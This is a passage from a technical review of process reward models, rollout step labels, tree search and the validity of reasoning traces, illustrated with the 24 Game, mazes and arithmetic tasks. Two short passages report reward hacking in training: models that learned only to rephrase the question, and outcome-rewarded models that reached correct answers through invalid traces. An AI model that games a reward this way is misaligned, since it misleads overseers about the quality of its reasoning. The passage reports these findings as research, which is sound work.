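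They also labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard estimates from four rollouts of a larger model matched 86% of these labels, but agreement fell with more rollouts. With N rollouts, a step gets a hard estimate of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single rollout from it succeeds. If the model succeeds from a poor step 5% of the time, that step gets a 1 in 19% of cases with four rollouts, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. With enough rollouts, the hard estimate only shows whether the model can ever succeed from the step. Soft estimates came closer to the human labels as N grew, though training on either kind gave similar results.

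A soft estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 0.5, this is about 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.07 with 50. With 8 rollouts, a step with p = 0.5 has a 29% chance of producing at most two or at least six successes, so it could easily look bad or good by luck.

The error is larger for an advantage because it is the difference between two estimates. In the invented example, the +0.56 for 10 − 4 = 6 has a standard error of about 0.07, so it is clearly real. The −0.02 for the model that can go back has a standard error of about 0.06, so 50 rollouts are too few to tell whether 4 + 4 = 8 hurt that model's chance of success. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take about 2,000 rollouts at each point.

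Sampling error matters much less for averages over many problems. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) tests *failure-prefix conditioning*, a training method that starts a model from the beginnings of its own wrong answers. The paper cuts wrong answers to 131 questions at every 10% of their length, from 10% to 90%, and samples 32 rollouts from each cut. The sampling error in the chance of recovery from a single cut can be as high as 0.09, but the average over all the questions is precise enough to show how that chance shrinks as the model starts from more of a wrong answer.

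More rollouts can't make a value a measure of correctness. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that hard estimates from seven models matched human correctness labels on only 61% to 67% of steps.

### Learning how far to trust a score

Most process reward models give each step a single number, which doesn't show how uncertain it is. A model trained on soft estimates is also trained to predict exactly 0.5 when 8 of 16 rollouts succeed, although the true value may differ. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, instead train a model, BetaPRM, to predict how likely each possible value is. It predicts a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, with a mean μ and a concentration κ. Training favours curves that make the observed number of successes likely. The standard deviation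 is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)), so when μ is 0.5, it is 0.25 for a κ of 3 and 0.05 for a κ of 99.

BetaPRM helped most when the selection rule took its uncertainty into account. It chose among 16 solutions to problems with images, with a penalty for solutions that contained many uncertain steps. On average, it beat a standard process reward model by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. BetaPRM can also decide when to stop sampling. The program stops once a pessimistic score for the best solution is higher than an optimistic score for every other one. Otherwise, it goes back to a doubtful step and samples new continuations from there. This used up to 33.57% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions and increased accuracy.

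### Measuring progress under another model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should include its advantage, since its Q-value also reflects how promising the trace already was. In their example, if a search with room for two partial solutions ranks candidates by Q-value, it keeps a step from a promising state that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops a step from a poorer state that raises it by 0.20.

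They also recommend measuring progress under a separate model, which they call the prover. Their score for a step is

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a),

where π is the model doing the search, μ is the prover and α sets the weight of progress. They train process advantage verifiers to predict the second part.

The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails from almost any step and a very strong one succeeds from almost any step, so in both cases nearly every advantage is close to zero. A very strong prover therefore gives a good step no more credit than a step that repeats the question. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's Q-values as rewards in training, models learned to do nothing but rephrase the question.

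One way to make a stronger prover is to give the same model K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If the model's value is p, the prover's value is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table uses invented values for a hard problem and an easier one.

| Value before and after the step | Advantage with 1 attempt | With 4 attempts | With 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 → 0.06 | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.39 |
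| 0.40 → 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.00 |

Extra attempts make progress easier to detect on the hard problem but harder to detect on the easier one. In Setlur and colleagues' searches, four attempts worked better than two or 32. The best prover for their 27-billion-parameter model was a 9-billion-parameter one, so a weaker model can help measure a stronger one's progress. Searches guided by these verifiers were over 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and choosing the one rated highest by a model trained on final answers.

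A later paper, *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026), also reports better results with advantages than with plain rollout estimates. Lee, Hong and Lee labelled the same 80,000 solutions in several ways and trained a process reward model on each set of labels. The model trained with advantages scored 49.6 on PRMBench, compared with 38.8 for the one trained on plain rollout estimates, but making its labels took 2.4 times as many tokens.

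Lee and colleagues' own method needs no rollouts. It measures how much a step raises the log-probability of the right answer, then subtracts the average rise for several wrong answers. The resulting model scored 58.8, and labelling took 84% less time and 98% fewer tokens than rollouts. The labels are noisy for early steps, when the model is still far from an answer. The method also needs an answer that isn't known in advance, so in the 24 Game, where the result is always 24, it would have to use a full expression such as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

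### Five reward levels from a planner

A planning program can label steps without sampling a language model. Pisano and Navigli (2026) did this in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* for problems written in PDDL, a standard formal language for planning. Their dataset, PDDL2PRM, contains 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems in eleven domains, including Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Each step gets one of five reward levels. The table shows how these levels could apply to the 24 Game.

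| Reward | Category | Meaning | Example at 4, 4, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-executable | The action's preconditions don't hold | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| 0.25 | Dead end | The goal is now out of reach | 4 + 4 = 8, if moves are final |
| 0.5 | Backtracking | The best plan now returns to an earlier state | 4 + 4 = 8, if the solver can undo moves |
| 0.75 | Suboptimal | The action is legal but on no optimal plan | None |
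| 1 | Optimal | The action is on an optimal plan | 10 − 4 = 6 |

To build the dataset, a program starts at a problem's initial state, draws random actions and labels each one. It then makes an optimal move and repeats the process until it reaches the goal. A planner finds the optimal moves using A* search with an estimate that never exceeds the true distance to the goal, which guarantees an optimal plan. Finally, the program uses templates to turn each action into a sentence.

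This procedure makes the labels precise but limits what they cover. The program advances only by optimal moves, so the dataset has no examples of steps that come after a mistake, which real search traces also contain. The levels 0.25 and 0.75 are rare because, as Pisano and Navigli explain, many of the domains have few dead ends, and the goal can still be reached from almost every state.

The table shows scores for process reward models trained with and without the planning data. The models had to find the first wrong step on ProcessBench, on MR-Ben (which covers subjects such as medicine, physics and logic), and in Rooms, a planning domain left out of training.

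| Model and its other training data | ProcessBench | MR-Ben | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 8.2 → 22.5 | 0.0 → 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 30.9 → 36.8 | 25.7 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 46.9 → 49.3 | 28.1 → 37.2 | 63.7 → 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, already trained | 73.5 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 35.9 | 17.3 → 90.3 |

Pisano and Navigli report an average relative gain of 13.4% on ProcessBench. Most of it comes from the model trained on Math-Shepherd, which started from a very low score. The other three models gained between 0.1 and 2.4 points. The gains outside mathematics are larger and more consistent.

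Some of the models also rejected more sound solutions. On one of ProcessBench's olympiad-level sets, the Qwen model trained on PRM800K accepted 57.3% of the sound solutions without the planning data and 52.7% with it, and its overall score on that set fell from 53.2 to 51.6. All three tests measure how well the models find the first wrong step, but not whether they learned to tell an optimal step from a detour.

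### What a single scale hides

PDDL2PRM's scale combines validity, viability and efficiency in one number, so the predictions of a model trained on it may not distinguish them. If the model gives a step equal chances of being illegal and optimal, its best prediction is 0.5, the same as for a step that certainly needs undoing. A search program should check the rules in the first case and look for a shorter route in the second.

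The order of the levels is also debatable. The scale ranks an illegal action below a dead end, which makes sense for a written proof, where one false step can ruin the argument. But a dead end can be the worse mistake in a game or a robot task, where an illegal action may have no effect. In Sokoban, trying to push a box through a wall changes nothing, while pushing it into the wrong corner is legal and loses the game.

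The distances between levels are just as arbitrary, since nothing in the problem makes a dead end exactly half as good as backtracking. This matters when someone averages the scores. A trace with one optimal step and one illegal step averages 0.5, the same as a trace with two steps that need undoing, even though only the first trace breaks the rules.

Rollout values are ambiguous in a different way. A value of 0.4 might mean that the step is doubtful, that it is sound but the rest of the problem is hard, or that the model rarely chooses the right next move. Three separate labels would avoid much of this confusion: whether the action is legal, whether the goal is still reachable, and how the step changes the remaining distance to the goal. Pisano and Navigli's planner can already supply all three.

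### How tree search uses step scores

A search program uses scores to decide which partial solutions to extend and which to drop. Greedy search extends only the one with the highest score. Beam search keeps a fixed number at each level. Monte Carlo tree search continues a partial solution to the end and uses the result to update the scores of the steps that led there.

Yao and colleagues' program for the 24 Game is a beam search in which GPT-4 supplies the scores. GPT-4 rates each state three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" by trying a few combinations and applying rules of thumb. It can rate 5, 5, 14 as "sure" because the numbers add up to 24, and 1, 2, 3 as "impossible" because they are too small. The program solved 45% of the games when it kept only the best state at each level, compared with 74% when it kept five.

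These ratings are judgements about viability. Measuring distance wouldn't help in this game, because all viable states with the same count of numbers are the same number of steps from 24. If GPT-4 rates the dead state 8, 10 as "maybe", the program may waste one of the five places in its beam, but if GPT-4 rates the viable state 4, 4, 10 as "impossible", the program may drop the beam's only route to a solution.

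*Mission Impossible* (Yan, Wu and Zhou, 2025) uses the same three ratings for questions that require several searches for information. Its system requires a reason with each rating and explores the most promising steps first. Using GPT-3.5-Turbo, it scored 54.47 on one set of questions, compared with 49.44 for the best earlier method. The system also learns from its failed branches, so the ratings may not explain the whole gain.

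Search methods can also lose their guarantees when a language model provides the scores. According to *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), this happens to A*, which is guaranteed to find a lowest-cost plan only if it never overestimates the remaining cost. Pisano and Navigli's planner meets this condition, but a language model's estimates may not.

### How accurate the scores must be

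In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024), Chen, White and colleagues tested how accurate a judge has to be for tree search to outperform generating a few complete solutions and picking the one with the highest score. On school mathematics and writing database queries, they simulated a judge that had the right answer but gave the opposite score a set share of the time. Tree search did worse when the judge was right at most 80% of the time and better when it was right about 90% of the time.

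Compounding errors are a likely reason. A judge that is right 80% of the time makes ten correct choices in a row in only 11% of cases, and one that is right 90% of the time does so in 35%. Keeping several candidates at each level reduces this effect but takes more computation.

Real judges at the time were mostly less than 90% accurate. GPT-4-Turbo chose the correct program over an incorrect one in 93.8% of mathematics problems but only about 76% of database queries. Models also had trouble judging unfinished programs, so the search had to complete each candidate before judging it. This made the search at least 10 to 20 times slower than the simpler method.

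Other work from 2024 also found that models were poor at judging unfinished work. In *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate steps in simulated household tasks. Its ratings correlated at only 0.133 with people's estimates of whether the task would succeed, and at 0.291 when it was also given the next three steps. In school mathematics, they scored steps by the probability that Llama-3-8B gave to the text. The first wrong step typically scored about as well as a correct one, and the difference became clear only a few steps later. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024), which uses the 24 Game, states in its subtitle that larger models excel in generation, not discrimination.

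Judges have since become much better at finding the first wrong step, as the later ProcessBench scores show, but this doesn't guarantee that they can guide a search. Cinquin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a solver of the same size.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among 8 solutions | 71.4% |
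| Best of 8 solutions, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 partial solutions | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 solutions is right | 79.8% |

No tree search beat picking the best of eight finished solutions, although the searches generated many more tokens. The last row shows that the solver often produced a right answer that the scorer failed to pick. Scores near the end of a solution correlated at about 0.5 with whether the answer was right, and scores ten steps earlier correlated at about 0.37. Cinquin and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the scorer judges early steps badly. But part of the drop is unavoidable, because the outcome is still undecided early in a solution and even perfect scores would predict it less well.

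This result is compatible with the gains Setlur and colleagues found. Setlur and colleagues trained their verifiers on rollouts from the models the verifiers guided or close relatives, and included a measure of progress. Cinquin and colleagues used an existing scorer and much smaller searches, with four partial solutions instead of up to 128. Both studies used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the accuracy figures may not apply to the newest judges.

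The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tree search works best where a program can check the final result or a judge can reliably tell good steps from bad ones. The main examples are mathematics with numerical answers and code with tests, where methods often report gains of 10% to 40% over a single solution in which the model always writes the most likely next token. Picking the best of several solutions is a harder baseline to beat, as the table shows.

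### Stopping a failing trace early

A score can also help decide when to abandon a whole trace. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) stops a long trace if bursts of backtracking in its first part suggest that it will fail. A single early correction doesn't count against it. At 2,000 words, this rule stopped 21.7% of traces on one problem set and 27.0% on another, with accuracies of 73.5% and 64.5%. Cutting off every trace longer than 2,000 words reduced accuracy to 10.0% and 6.7%, because many long traces recover from their mistakes.

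The signs of failure depend on the task. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) studies logic problems in which a model has to find values that satisfy a set of conditions or show that none exist. When a solution existed, failing traces gradually narrowed to repeated checking. When there was none, the model used the wrong procedure from the start in failing traces, testing possible values instead of looking for a contradiction. The paper's method could flag some wrong traces before they reached an answer, but it worked much better on some models than on others.

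## When valid steps fail and invalid steps succeed

Validity and effectiveness are separate properties, and a step can have either without the other. The table shows a 24 Game step for each combination. The quoted steps come from faulty versions of the running trace.

| | Effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4, 6 | 4 + 4 = 8, leaving 8, 10 |
| Invalid | "13 − 9 = 5, leaving 4, 4, 10" | "13 − 9 = 5, leaving 4, 5, 10" |

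Both invalid steps contain the same false equation. The first is in the variant trace, where the later steps don't use the equation and still reach 24. In the second, the model carries the 5 forward and gets stuck, because 4, 5 and 10 can't make 24.

This matters for training process reward models, because the two common kinds of label differ on such steps. Correctness labels mark 4 + 4 = 8 as correct and "13 − 9 = 5, leaving 4, 4, 10" as incorrect. Rollout labels record how often a model finishes correctly from a step, so they can rank the false equation higher. If the model generating the rollouts never backtracks, it always fails after 4 + 4 = 8, but it may well succeed after the false equation.

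### Rollout labels and correctness labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that training on rollout labels produces a value model, which predicts future success, rather than a model that checks the current step. The model that completes the solution may correct a wrong step or make its own mistake after a correct one.

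To compare the labels, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets. They labeled one group of 860,000 solutions twice, once using rollouts and once using Qwen2.5-72B as a judge. They also used two existing datasets, Math-Shepherd (rollout labels) and PRM800K (human labels). The table gives each model's score at finding the first error on ProcessBench, and how often it picked a solution with the right answer from eight candidates.

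| Labels | Solutions | ProcessBench | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge, new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels produced the model that was best at finding errors, and it used the fewest solutions. The models in the last three rows rank in the opposite order at picking a solution, which a scorer can do without locating errors. This reversal is weak evidence, though, because the three models are within one percentage point of each other and taking the most common answer did better than all of them (66.2%).

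The ProcessBench differences are much larger. The two middle rows use the same solutions, so the gap between them comes from the labels, although training on the judge's labels also transfers knowledge from a 72-billion-parameter model. On Omni-MATH, one of the olympiad-level sets, the model trained on the new rollout labels accepted only 54.4% of the sound solutions, compared with 86.3% for the model trained on human labels. This is expected of a value model, because the chance of success on a hard problem is low even after a sound step.

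Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the rollouts identified the same step as the first error. About 40% remained, and training on them gave roughly the same ProcessBench score as training on all the judge's labels. The filter works by removing disputed cases, which include many of the steps that are valid but ineffective, or invalid but effective.

They used this filter for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the scorer with which Cinquin and colleagues later found no benefit from tree search.

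### Where rollout labels go wrong

Rollout labels can place the first error too early or too late. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared the labels from four small models with the human labels in ProcessBench. They also measured what they call self-confidence, the share of a model's own attempts at a question that end with the right answer.

Labels that came too early were concentrated on questions with low self-confidence. For example, a model that rarely solves 4, 9, 10, 13 may fail in all its rollouts after the sound step 13 − 9 = 4, which then counts as an error. Labels that came too late were spread more evenly for the Llama model. For the stronger Qwen model, they were concentrated on questions with high self-confidence, where the model could repair an error and still finish correctly.

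To correct for the model's ability, Ding and colleagues divide a step's share of successful rollouts by the model's self-confidence, which is how often it solves that question, and cap the result at 1. If three of eight rollouts succeed (0.375) and the model solves the question half the time, the step's label is 0.75. They use these soft labels near the predicted error, where labels are least precise, and hard labels for earlier steps. They also avoid questions where self-confidence is low.

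A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 197,000 solutions labelled this way scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 from human labels and about twice the 28.9 from Math-Shepherd. The paper describes this as a rise from 19.9, but that is the same model's score when prompted to judge without training for it. The comparison with Math-Shepherd is better evidence about the labels, though the training sets also contain different solutions.

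The average also doesn't show that, even after the correction, the new model often rejects sound steps in hard problems. On the two olympiad-level sets, it accepted only 47.8% and 53.1% of the sound solutions, while the model trained on human labels accepted 87.3% and 86.3%. The new model made up for this by finding more of the errors.

### Scoring correctness and potential separately

Another approach is to keep both kinds of label. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DuaShepherd*, trained one model to predict both a step's correctness, learned from PRM800K, and its potential, learned from Math-Shepherd's rollouts. Since neither dataset had both labels, they first trained a scorer on each and used the two scorers to label the Math-Shepherd solutions. They scored each step by multiplying its predicted correctness by its predicted potential.

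With invented scores, the four 24 Game steps might look like this:

| Step | Correctness | Potential | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 + 4 = 8 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "13 − 9 = 5, leaving 4, 4, 10" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| "13 − 9 = 5, leaving 4, 5, 10" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The product identifies the one step that is both correct and promising. But like the single scale in PDDL2PRM, it does not distinguish between kinds of fault, in this case a legal step that leads to a dead end and a harmless mistake.

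The next table compares the two outputs with their product. The last three rows show how often each picked a correct answer from 64 solutions to a competition problem, for each of the three models that wrote solutions.

| Test | Correctness | Potential | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 59.0 | 27.2 | 65.5 |
| Best of 64, Mistral-7B | 50.6% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Best of 64, DeepSeekMath-7B | 62.6% | 56.0% | 62.2% |
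| Best of 64, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80.4% | 82.4% | 82.4% |

The product helped most on ProcessBench. Part of that gain may come from the threshold. Wu and colleagues count a step as wrong if its score is below 0.5, and a product of two probabilities is never higher than either of them, so it flags every step that either output flags, and some others. For picking solutions, the product clearly beat both outputs with only one of the three models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the most common answer was right more often (84.0%) than the answer picked by any of these scores.

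The paper justifies the product by the chain rule of probability, which requires the chance of success *given that the steps so far are correct*. Rollouts instead measure the chance of success whether or not those steps are correct. The two scores were also strongly correlated (0.81 over all the solutions tested), although the paper calls them orthogonal. Among solutions with wrong answers, the correlation was only 0.39.

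### Correct plans after invalid traces

Models can also succeed after invalid steps. Valmeekam and colleagues measured how often this happened in their maze models, which have about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch. They counted any legal path to the goal as correct, even if a shorter one existed.

One model was trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, and a second on 500,000 mazes with randomly placed walls. On new mazes of the same type, the first model found a correct path in 79.9% of cases, and about 97% of those paths came after a valid trace. On random-wall mazes, the second model found a correct path in 56.2% of cases, and only 81.1% of those came after a valid trace.

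The two measures diverged more on longer searches. For this test, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 loop-free mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long.

| Length of the A* trace | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 tokens | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 51.8% |

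Longer traces have more chances to contain a violation, but length explains only part of the decline in validity. The traces in the last row are a little under twice as long as those in the second. If the chance of a violation per entry were the same in both rows, validity would fall from 87.9% to about 78%, not to 51.8%, so the model must also be making more errors per entry.

### Training on traces from other mazes

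Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether the traces had to be correct to be useful by pairing each maze and its correct path with the A* trace of an unrelated maze. Models trained on these mismatched traces never produced a valid trace, yet they often did better than models trained on the correct ones. The table gives the share of correct paths.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
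|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Loop-free | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Random walls | Same type | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Cave-like | Not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The advantage on random-wall mazes also appeared when they retrained the models from a different random start (86.8% against 64.9%). When they swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy fell and then rose as the share of swapped traces grew. They conclude that accuracy depends more on consistency than on whether the traces are correct.

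The models may still be doing relevant computation when they find these paths. The network processes the maze again with every token it writes, and it can use that processing even if the token is irrelevant. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which meaningless filler tokens helped models on problems whose parts can be solved in parallel. Irrelevant tokens may help in the same way in the maze experiments.

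Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. The table shows the effect when each model was tested on the type of maze it was trained on.

| Training mazes and traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, correct | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
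| Loop-free, swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls, correct | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

In the third row, accuracy rose by 33 percentage points while validity among correct paths fell by almost half. Rewarding only the outcome makes this possible. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that this kind of reward is zero for every step before the last, and the last step gets a score for the whole response. A trace with a violation therefore gets the same reward as a valid one if both end in a correct path.

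### Invalid traces in grade-school arithmetic

In September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swapping experiment on a different task, arithmetic word problems generated by iGSM, and got a different result. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and the question is how many organs the marsh contains. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22.

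A solution defines one quantity per sentence. The checker tests whether each sentence uses only quantities already defined, takes the inputs the problem specifies, and calculates correctly. It also tests whether the last sentence answers the question. The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23.

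With correct training traces, the share of right answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% to 31.6% as the number of operations grew:

| Operations | Right answers | Invalid traces among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

Training for twice as long hardly changed this. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 366 of them, the fault was visible in the trace itself, and was usually that the checker couldn't parse it. The other 384 looked like proper solutions and had correct arithmetic, but didn't match the problem. Nearly all of these (377) used a wrong input at some step.

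In 234 of the 377 cases, the answer was still correct because the wrong input or the result had the same value as the right one. In another 119, the solution later multiplied the wrong value by zero. A similar error can occur in the 24 Game. After 13 − 9 = 4, there are two 4s, one calculated and one dealt. If a model writes 4 × (10 − 4) = 24 and uses the dealt 4 both times, the values are right, but it has used one number twice and left out 13 and 9.

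Such coincidences are unusually common in iGSM because there are only 23 possible values and a single zero can cancel the effect of many others. The answer is 0 in about 15% of the problems. The 31.6% figure is therefore partly due to the task and can't be used as an estimate for arithmetic in general.

The checker also passes some bad solutions because it doesn't test which operation combines the inputs. In one example, a model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile. The trace passed because it used all the right quantities, but the answer was wrong. At 20 operations, 124 of the 132 valid traces with wrong answers had this kind of fault. Most of these wrong answers therefore came from errors the checker missed, rather than from sound reasoning.

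### Swapped and shuffled arithmetic traces

The next table shows how the training traces affected accuracy. For the shuffled versions, Puduppully and colleagues randomly reordered all the tokens from the first 10% or 30% of a trace's sentences and left the rest intact.

| Training traces | 1–15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
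| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

Models with swapped traces did slightly worse than models with no trace. Their average of 81.7% looks high only because most of the problems in that column are short. On problems with 20 or more operations, they did hardly better than always answering 0 would have.

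The models trained on shuffled traces produced no traces that passed the checker, yet with 10% shuffled they were as accurate as the models trained on correct traces. The scrambled block still contains the names and numbers from the first steps, and readable calculations follow it. A shuffled trace can therefore be invalid as a whole but still contain most of the working that the answer depends on, whereas a swapped trace does not.

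### Legal moves and wrong answers in ChainSearch

The opposite case, legal steps that don't lead to a solution, is easy to see in ChainSearch, a task that Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues introduced in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (October 2026). It is a version of Countdown with six numbers, in which returns to earlier states are written out. For example, with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the move 6 × 75 = 450 is legal but makes the target unreachable. The move 10 × 50 = 500 leads to a solution, since 500 − 75 = 425.

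A model of only 3 million parameters was trained in two stages, first on random searches that followed the rules but didn't have to reach the target, and then on searches that a modified A* program had guided to a solution. It was tested after each stage, on 504 problems the first time and 9,000 the second.

| Measure | After random searches | After guided searches |
|---|---|---|
| Legal operations | 93.58% | 96.37% |
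| Correctly updated states | 92.93% | 95.16% |
| Correct final expressions | 25.20% | 71.12% |

Accuracy nearly tripled while the share of legal operations rose by less than three percentage points. The model could already produce legal operations after the first stage, and the second stage mainly improved its choice among them.

However, small differences in legality add up over a trace. If errors were independent, a trace with 20 operations would be fully legal 27% of the time after the first stage and 48% after the second. Some of the gain in accuracy could therefore come from fewer illegal operations rather than better choices, and the table doesn't show how much comes from each.

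Nwadike and colleagues also compared how the model represents the two properties internally. One direction in its internal activity marks states from which the target is still reachable, and another marks traces that will end correctly. Identical directions would be 0 degrees apart and unrelated ones 90. These two were about 60 degrees apart even in the part of the network where they were most alike, so the model's representations of the two properties overlap only partly.

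### Why the maze and arithmetic results differ

The most likely reason is that the two tasks differ in how much work the model has to do in sequence. A maze is fully visible in the prompt, and a network can examine many parts of it at once, for example to rule out blocked corridors. The path is also a long answer, and each move the model writes records its current position. An iGSM answer is a single number at the end of a chain of calculations, each using an earlier result.

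Puduppully and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The unfamiliar mazes have a new layout on a grid of the same size, while the harder arithmetic problems need more operations. Their results by problem length support this, since models trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only about 20% of those with 15. The content of the trace seems to matter once the chain is too long for the network to complete internally.

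This doesn't explain why correct traces did so much worse than swapped ones on random-wall mazes. One possible reason is that the models trained on correct traces often failed to complete a trace properly. Across all five types of test maze, 31% of the random-wall model's responses contained text that the checker couldn't parse, compared with 4% for its swapped counterpart. Errors in a trace can also affect the answer of a model that relies on it, whereas a model trained on swapped traces has learned that they are unrelated to its maze.

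A stricter checker raises the rate of invalid traces but doesn't affect the accuracy figures. The maze and arithmetic checkers reject a whole trace for one fault, while ChainSearch counts operations individually. The variant 24 Game trace, with one false calculation out of five, would score zero as a whole trace and 80% by individual operations. The share of invalid maze traces therefore can't be compared directly with the share of illegal ChainSearch moves.

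### Evidence from pretrained models

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the A* traces written as sentences. The table gives the share of correct paths.

| Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
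| Cave-like | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

The researchers regard these results as largely consistent with those of the small models, because swapped traces raised accuracy on mazes of the same type far above the untrained model's 1.3%. But training on paths alone raised it just as much. Compared with that baseline, swapped traces did not improve accuracy on most types of maze and lowered it on the cave-like ones, while correct traces raised it by 21 points on long corridors. The pretrained model therefore behaved more like the arithmetic models than like the small maze models. The researchers also point out that it may have seen maze problems before.

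In pretrained models, there is more evidence that right answers and valid traces don't always occur together than that swapped traces help. Puduppully and colleagues cite a question-answering study by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, who fine-tuned models on traces that a program could check. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems. Yeadon and colleagues examined frontier models' physics solutions, which are weaker evidence of the same separation because their false steps rarely affected the argument for the answer.

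The reinforcement learning result may matter more for large models, since developers have trained some of them in a similar way. Puduppully and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for right answers and correct format, regardless of the content of its reasoning. The maze experiments show that validity can fall under such a reward, though it hardly changed in the models trained on loop-free mazes. Researchers would have to measure validity in a large model to know whether it falls there, and no program can check the trace for most of that model's tasks.

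## Necessity: whether a step could be left out

A trace can contain steps that are legal and correct but that it could have done without. Lu and colleagues' definition tests for this by deletion. Other researchers use other tests, and these can disagree even on a plan of three actions. In 1993 Fink and Yang, in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, gave the example of someone who has a kettle of cold water and wants a cup of hot water:

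1. Boil the water by putting the kettle on a stove.
2. Pour the water into a cup.
3. Put the cup in a microwave.

Either the stove or the microwave would be enough on its own. The table shows the results of four tests of necessity on this plan. In all four, "the water is hot" counts as the same fact wherever the water is.

| Test | Stove | Pouring | Microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan fails without the action | No | Yes | No |
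| The action lies on the dependency path to the goal | No | Yes | Yes |
| The action adds something not yet established | Yes | Yes | No |
| The action belongs to a shortest solution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

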